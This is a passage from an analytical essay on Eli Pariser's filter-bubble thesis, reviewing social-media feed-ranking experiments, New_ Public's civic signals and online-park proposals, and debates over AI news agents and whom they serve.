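Nyhan and colleagues found that cutting like-minded content by a third had no measurable effect on eight measures, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization either. Both experiments changed one source of information for at most three months, during a bitter campaign. Many participants had already used the platforms for years, and the experiments cannot show what effect that had.

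An experiment published in *Nature* in 2026 suggests that earlier years of exposure to an algorithm may matter. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues studied 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in 2023. They found that the algorithmic feed moved political views towards conservatism, and that the shift persisted after users returned to a chronological feed, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. PsyPost reports that the researchers had suspected such lasting effects were why switching off the algorithm did nothing in the Meta studies. One possible explanation is that people keep following accounts the algorithm showed them after it is switched off. Even in this experiment, affective polarisation did not change.

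Experiments that exposed people to opposing political views have had mixed results. The economist Ro'ee Levy found that subscribing to opposing news outlets slightly reduced polarisation, while the sociologist Chris Bail and colleagues found that exposure to opposing views could increase it. Pariser's proposal does not distinguish between civil and insulting expressions of opposing views.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues sorted posts by hostility instead of by political side in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition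 to bipartisanship, and marked it as hostile if it had four or more. After three days with normal feeds, one group spent a week with hostile posts moved far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, another group saw more hostile posts.

People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees cooler. Both estimates are uncertain. The first has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. A fluke is less likely, though, because the effects ran in opposite directions, as expected. Piccardi and colleagues measured these feelings the day after the experiment ended and don't know how long the change lasted. They found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent.

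The longest of these tests came closest to what Pariser had asked for. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. On average, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades. The rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

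One ranking, "Add News", filled up to 15 per cent of the feed with posts from 95 credible news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests. It reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but did not measurably increase people's knowledge of the news, which was its purpose. Its users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. This is a poor result for Pariser, who wanted important news in the feed so that citizens would know about it. The test may understate what a platform could achieve, because the extension changed feeds only on desktop computers, not on phones.

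Stray and colleagues' results on time spent are more favorable to Pariser's argument. He had expected civic designs to reduce clicks, at least at first. Across the five rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

### Turning a value into a ranking objective

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), by researchers from universities, Meta, Google Research, Spotify and the BBC, discusses the general problem of turning values into rankings. A formula cannot maximise "an informed public" or "less hatred", so somebody has to choose features of a post that represent each value, find a way to score every post for them, and decide how much the scores should affect the order of posts. The experiments above illustrate these choices.

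Piccardi and colleagues took their eight features from earlier social science research. The idea of turning such measures directly into objectives comes from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023). Human raters checked the language model's scores. The researchers also chose to set the threshold at four features and to push hostile posts below everything else instead of just marking them down.

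One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested used a score that is easy to write out:

score = average(compassion, curiosity, reasoning, …) − average(insult, identity attack, moral outrage, …)

Software estimates each quality from the text. The formula leaves out engagement, but engagement still had an influence because the ranking only reordered the 30 to 50 posts that the platform had already selected. The ranking reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. A version without the subtraction had no significant effect, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

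A score can also rise without advancing the value it is meant to measure. "Add News" exposed people to credible news, which is easy to count, but did not increase their knowledge of the news.

Asking users avoids some of this guesswork. According to Milli and colleagues, many platforms already predict how people would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. These questions resemble Pariser's "Important" button, except that they ask about interest rather than importance. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so their answers are harder to predict, and engagement still counts most in ranking.

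None of this settles who should pick the values. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, a panel of academic judges helped choose three of the five rankings, and the researchers chose the other two, which used Google's software and had some Google funding. Another ranking relied on a language model's estimate of what average Republicans and average Democrats would both find valuable, which leaves out anyone who is neither. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users choose from 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, to reorder their feeds. It is a far more detailed version of Pariser's slider, and both let users shut out whatever they dislike.

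Milli and colleagues tried a compromise that ranked tweets by users' wishes and applied the researchers' own value only to break ties. Ties were common because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent about each tweet. When the researchers broke them by favouring tweets without hostility towards the other party, instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility and did not show people more of their own side.

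## From repairing feeds to public spaces and AI agents, 2016 to 2026

In November 2016, Pariser was still asking Facebook to improve its feed. Donald Trump had just won the presidency, and many commentators blamed the filter bubble for hiding his popularity from his opponents. In Newton's *The author of The Filter Bubble*, an interview for the technology site The Verge, Pariser said that Facebook should "take its responsibility as arbiter of truth and an editor more seriously". But he called the argument that Facebook had won the election for Trump "overly simplistic", because most Americans still got their news from local television. He thought the bubble instead helped explain why liberals and people on the coasts were surprised by the result.

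He was more worried that fake and heavily slanted stories were eroding trust in all news. He suggested something like PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages by the links pointing to them, with links from highly ranked pages counting for more. Facebook could then demote the spam sites that people in Macedonia were running, without having to declare the *New York Times* good and another paper bad. This fits poorly with his 2011 argument, because deciding that links are the test of authority is an editorial choice, like picking the principles for drawing an electoral map. The formula might well catch spam, but Facebook couldn't use it to judge whether a true report matters.

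Newton also asked whether Upworthy, with its progressive audience, was part of the problem. Pariser answered that getting people to talk about climate change was valuable even if the site had a point of view, since the subject competed in the feed with "some guy surfing off his roof". He added that Upworthy showed its audience sympathetic portraits of people unlike them, including Trump supporters. In his first answer, he put importance ahead of balance, as he had in 2011 when he said he worried most about people ignoring common problems.

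### From information to people

Pariser and Talia Stroud, who studies media and politics at the University of Texas at Austin, first asked how a platform might rank content for democracy. In his 2019 TED talk, *What obligation do social media platforms have to the greater good?*, Pariser said they had come to see the crisis as a problem about people more than about information. He compared social media to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert that is good to visit for a week but was never meant to be a home. For better models he turned to urban planners, who had learned that successful public places give people cues about how to behave.

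He explained the idea further in Schiffer's *'Filter Bubble' author Eli Pariser*, a Verge interview of November 2019. The same people, he said, will lower their voices in a library and behave differently in a bar. Programmers can make an act impossible on a platform, but a city needs laws and customs to stop people from throwing bricks through windows. Pariser thought technology companies had concentrated on code and neglected who leads a space and shows newcomers what to do there. He gave Reddit some credit because its separate forums have clear rules and moderators.

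In the same interview, he withdrew an important assumption of his book, that some of the trouble in public debate came from a lack of exposure to other views. "As a liberal, when I read Fox News, it confirms my bad opinions," he said. He now thought the way people came into contact mattered instead. The experiments on feeds mostly support him. Cutting like-minded posts on Facebook did not measurably change how people felt about the other party, while moving hostile posts down the feed on X made people feel slightly warmer toward it.

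Pariser had retracted only one of his two reasons for changing what feeds contain, the one about what people think of their opponents. The other still applied, because someone who has never heard of an oil spill needs to hear about it whether or not she likes Fox News viewers.

He also continued to call for openness. He supported the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a Senate bill meant to make large companies disclose how their algorithms work. He valued it mainly as public education and called it "necessary but not sufficient". He complained that outsiders could not study Facebook. He also guessed that some people were "super bubbled" while others were not, and the 2020 election studies later supported this guess.

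He now called for platforms "that are publicly owned", alongside private ones that served the public better. He told Schiffer that people look after what they own, and that nobody felt responsible for picking up the trash on Facebook. But people litter in public parks too. The sense of ownership he describes probably depends more on a space being small, and on its members having a say in it, than on who legally owns it.

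### Fourteen signals

Pariser and Stroud called their project Civic Signals and later renamed it New_ Public. They wanted to define what a good online public space would do, whereas Pariser's 2011 book had mostly discussed importance and opposing views. According to New_ Public's *A New Year, A New Way of Meeting*, the team spent two years reviewing research and talking to hundreds of experts with a range of political outlooks, then checked the results with focus groups and a survey. New_ Public's *Provocations for a Better Future* reports that YouGov surveyed more than 20,000 people in 20 countries, with funding from the Omidyar Network. In January 2021 the founders released a list of 14 qualities, which they call signals, with a white paper on each.

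The signals fall into four groups. A good space should be welcoming and safe, help people understand the world, connect them across divides, and let them act together. Individual signals include "Cultivate belonging" and "Boost community resilience". Understanding and connection were already part of the 2011 argument. Safety and common action are largely new, and ranking news stories can't settle them because they concern how people treat one another and what they do together.

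The survey asked heavy users of each platform how important each quality was and how well the platform provided it. In July 2020 the researchers went back to 3,368 respondents in Brazil, Germany, Malaysia, South Africa and the United States. New_ Public's *New Report! Digital Platform Experiences During the Pandemic* (2021) reports that fewer than half of each platform's heavy users thought it did well on any one quality. WhatsApp came closest to half, with 48 per cent saying it made them feel connected to others. Only 6 per cent of Facebook Messenger's heavy users thought it could help them recover from a crisis in their community.

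These users' impressions don't measure whether anyone was better informed or less isolated. A messaging app may also score badly on disaster recovery because nobody designed it for that. Still, the list makes "civic values" much more specific. For example, a company that claims to promote belonging can at least ask its users whether they feel they belong.

The list has no rule for cases where the qualities conflict, such as when a remark that helps one group understand the world makes another feel unwelcome. A survey also cannot settle which qualities matter. During the pandemic, more heavy users wanted platforms to help people become informed citizens, but fewer thought it important for platforms to help different groups interact. If popularity decided what went on the list, contact across divides would have counted for less just before a bitter American election. Pariser and Stroud need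 another reason to keep it. Pariser faced the same problem when callers to a radio programme asked him who decides what people need.

### Parks and their keepers

Pariser made his fullest case for public spaces the month before that election, in the *Wired* essay *To Mend a Broken Internet, Create Online Parks* (Pariser, 2020). The essay begins with Fort Greene Park in Brooklyn. In 1846 New York had no public parks, only walled pleasure gardens for people who could pay. Walt Whitman used the front page of the newspaper he edited to campaign for a park that would admit everyone. Pariser argued that Facebook and Twitter were more like the pleasure gardens because, although anyone could enter, the owners made the rules.

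Pariser thought companies that depend on venture capital were badly suited to running public spaces. They have to grow fast, so they remove anything that slows users down. But public life needs what he calls friction, the chance of running into people one would rather avoid and having to come to terms with them. Fast growth also favours leaders who decide quickly and alone. He blamed Twitter's long failure to protect women and people of colour on decision-makers who did not face the same harassment. A shared space also needs constant care from people like librarians, whose work gets more expensive as more people arrive.

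Friction could avoid a problem with his 2011 slider, which let people shut out whatever they did not want to see. Visitors to a park cannot choose who else is there, and no editor has to choose for them, but they can stay at home. A presenter on WNYC Studios' *Imagining Our Social Media Future* wondered whether the platforms Pariser had in mind would be very interesting. Pariser replied that this depended on whether one finds libraries and parks interesting. City dwellers without gardens had a strong reason to use Fort Greene Park, whereas an online park has to compete with every other app on the phone.

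Pariser expected the money to be hard to find, since building a product that millions of people use easily can cost billions. He was wary of relying on a rich donor and preferred an idea from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a tax on targeted advertising to pay for things like local journalism. To show that Americans already value public space at such prices, he cited a calculation that Central Park's land is worth $37 trillion. That figure can't be right, because it is well over the annual output of the American economy. Even a correct figure would be weak evidence of what taxpayers would spend on a website.

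Pariser's best working example is Front Porch Forum, which he described in The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021). It runs a discussion forum for every town in Vermont and reportedly reaches about two-thirds of the state's households. Moderators read every post before it goes out and return any that are too rude. Members get all the posts in one daily email, so two people who want to keep an argument going have to wait a day for each reply, and most give up. Members also use their real names and will probably run into anyone they insult.

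Front Porch Forum addresses the loss of a shared front page, since everyone in a town gets the same email, but it doesn't help news from places like Afghanistan reach them. Pariser acknowledged that it is a private business, which weakens his case for public ownership. But it has no venture capital or plans for rapid growth, which strengthens his case against growth.

In the same interview, Pariser said that *The Filter Bubble* had been too "content-centric" and that what people believe depends heavily on whom they know. He thought that few people join an extremist movement because of one video, but that people can fall into a community, find meaning in it and come to share its beliefs. On this view, platforms are still responsible because they recommend groups and contacts, an influence the 2015 Facebook study left out.

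The Markup had just released a tool that showed the feeds of Trump voters and Biden voters side by side, using data from a national panel of more than 2,500 people. Pariser found stories in the Trump voters' feed that he had never heard of. He also noticed that the tool showed what differed most between the feeds, so it left out the cute animals both sides enjoyed.

Software for small communities has since become far cheaper to make. New_ Public's managing director, Angelica Quicksey, discussed this with a newsletter writer in June 2026. Johnson writes in *We Don't Have to Build the Filter Bubble of One* that a platform for 500 people that once cost millions now costs a few hundred dollars a month. That removes much of the funding problem Pariser described in 2020, at least for a neighbourhood or a book club. Moderation is still a problem, because most moderators, whom New_ Public calls stewards,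 are unpaid, and burnout is the most common reason such communities collapse.

AI could take over routine moderation, but volunteers left with only the disputes may quit sooner. Quicksey pointed to research on call centres, where staff burned out faster after companies sent the easy queries to self-service systems, apparently because the easy work had given them some rest. The parallel is only suggestive, because call-centre staff can't choose their hours as volunteers can. Paying stewards would be a more direct solution, but it brings back the funding problem. In *Civic Information Architecture*, Zuckerman (2026) still calls experiments in community ownership of social networks promising. Pariser had borrowed the phrase "digital public infrastructure" from Zuckerman, a media scholar.

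### After the Feed

In May 2026 Pariser and his colleagues at New_ Public published *After the Feed*, an 80-page slide presentation. They expect the social feed to be replaced as the main source of information by AI agents, systems that act for a user, for example by gathering the news. *AI may be the new gatekeepers*, a blog post from the same month, quotes the central claim: "Agentic interfaces are the new intermediaries for information about the world around you." The interface might be a conversation with a chatbot or a morning briefing, made "for an audience of one". In 2011, Pariser had described algorithms taking over from editors. The presentation describes AI agents taking over in turn, and calls them the "new new gatekeepers".

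Such agents already exist. CJR's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* names ChatGPT Pulse and Huxe, which write personal news briefings using data on a user's calendar, emails and interests. An agent that summarises the day's news in a page has to leave out nearly all of it, so Pariser's point that no selection is neutral applies at least as strongly as it did to Google. It is much less certain how soon most people will rely on one. Public Media Innovators, a newsletter for American public broadcasters, cites a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults. About half used chatbots and 42 per cent used AI to look for information, but only 13 per cent used it to get news.

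The phrase "filter bubble of one" comes from Quicksey, not Pariser. Johnson explains it by saying that the old filter bubble at least had other people in it, but Pariser originally defined the bubble as something each person is in alone. Briefings do still differ from feeds, because two people with different feeds might come across the same article and either could send it to the other, while nobody else will ever read a person's briefing. In 2011, Pariser proposed a map showing how many other visitors were reading each story on a news site. An agent would have to count events or sources instead, because each briefing has only one reader.

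*After the Feed* expects bots and machine-written posts to ruin the big platforms and drive users into group chats and other small spaces, where trust becomes the scarce resource. It looks to people for a remedy and recommends "thick reputation", which a person earns by contributing to a community for years or by having trusted members vouch for her, since followers and verification badges are easy to fake. It also calls for support for stewards and for open protocols that let people take their history from one community to another. AI would serve as a community's shared memory. The presentation adds that "you probably don't want to hang out with your best friend's agent", as quoted by tchop, a company that sells community apps and so has an interest in the forecast.

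All this follows from Pariser's turn from content to relationships, and it may well produce better places to talk, but it offers less to someone who reads a briefing alone. The recommendations that Johnson, Public Media Innovators and tchop report from the presentation concern communities, and none sets a rule for what an agent should put in the briefing. They include no counterpart to Pariser's "Important" button or his reserved places for major stories. A trusted group chat can bring someone news she did not ask for, but only if another member has heard it.

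Pariser's concern about personal data carries over more easily to agents. According to the presentation, agents can draw on a user's inbox, calendar and documents, while the old filters relied mostly on online activity. The 1973 principles that he wanted made into law, such as the right to stop a new use of one's data, matter more when that data includes private emails.

New_ Public is also still interested in feeds. In September 2026 its newsletter introduced MySky, a tool by the researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta that works with any account on the social network Bluesky. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes it as a feed whose workings users can see and change, which is close to what Pariser asked of Facebook in 2011.

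### Whom an agent serves

A user can instruct an agent in ordinary words, which gives her far finer control than a slider would, but she cannot easily tell whether it follows her instructions. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, which presents a report by Sally Hubbard, asks how someone who questions an agent about politics could know whether hidden commercial or political interests had shaped the answer. It points out that the companies that make the agents have always worked primarily for their shareholders. Labels on sponsored material would help a little, but Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, thinks the harder question is whether the agent is loyal to its user at all.

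In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar propose a way to secure that loyalty. They warn that agents controlled by the big platforms would deepen surveillance and make it harder to leave. They want "agent advocates" that users control, which they think requires public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. These measures address the lock-in that Pariser complained of in 2011. They would also give users more control than he proposed, because a user who can take her agent elsewhere doesn't depend on Facebook to build a slider.

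Loyalty alone does not meet Pariser's demand that people see what is important or unwelcome. A loyal agent that follows the user's clicks will recommend *Ace Ventura* every night. One that follows her considered wishes can remind her that she meant to read about the war. It can also warn her of an oil spill off her own coast without being asked, as a good lawyer brings a client bad news. This would satisfy the part of Pariser's argument that appeals to readers' own better intentions.

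An agent whose only duty is to its user would not satisfy the part of Pariser's case that he took from Dewey, in which citizens need to know about harms that fall on strangers. Like a lawyer, the agent would owe those strangers very little. If a baseball fan tells his agent, after careful thought, that he wants only scores, it could still include in each briefing a story that everyone gets, as Yahoo News once did on its front page. But somebody would have to choose that story, and if the fan controls the agent, he can tell it to leave the story out.
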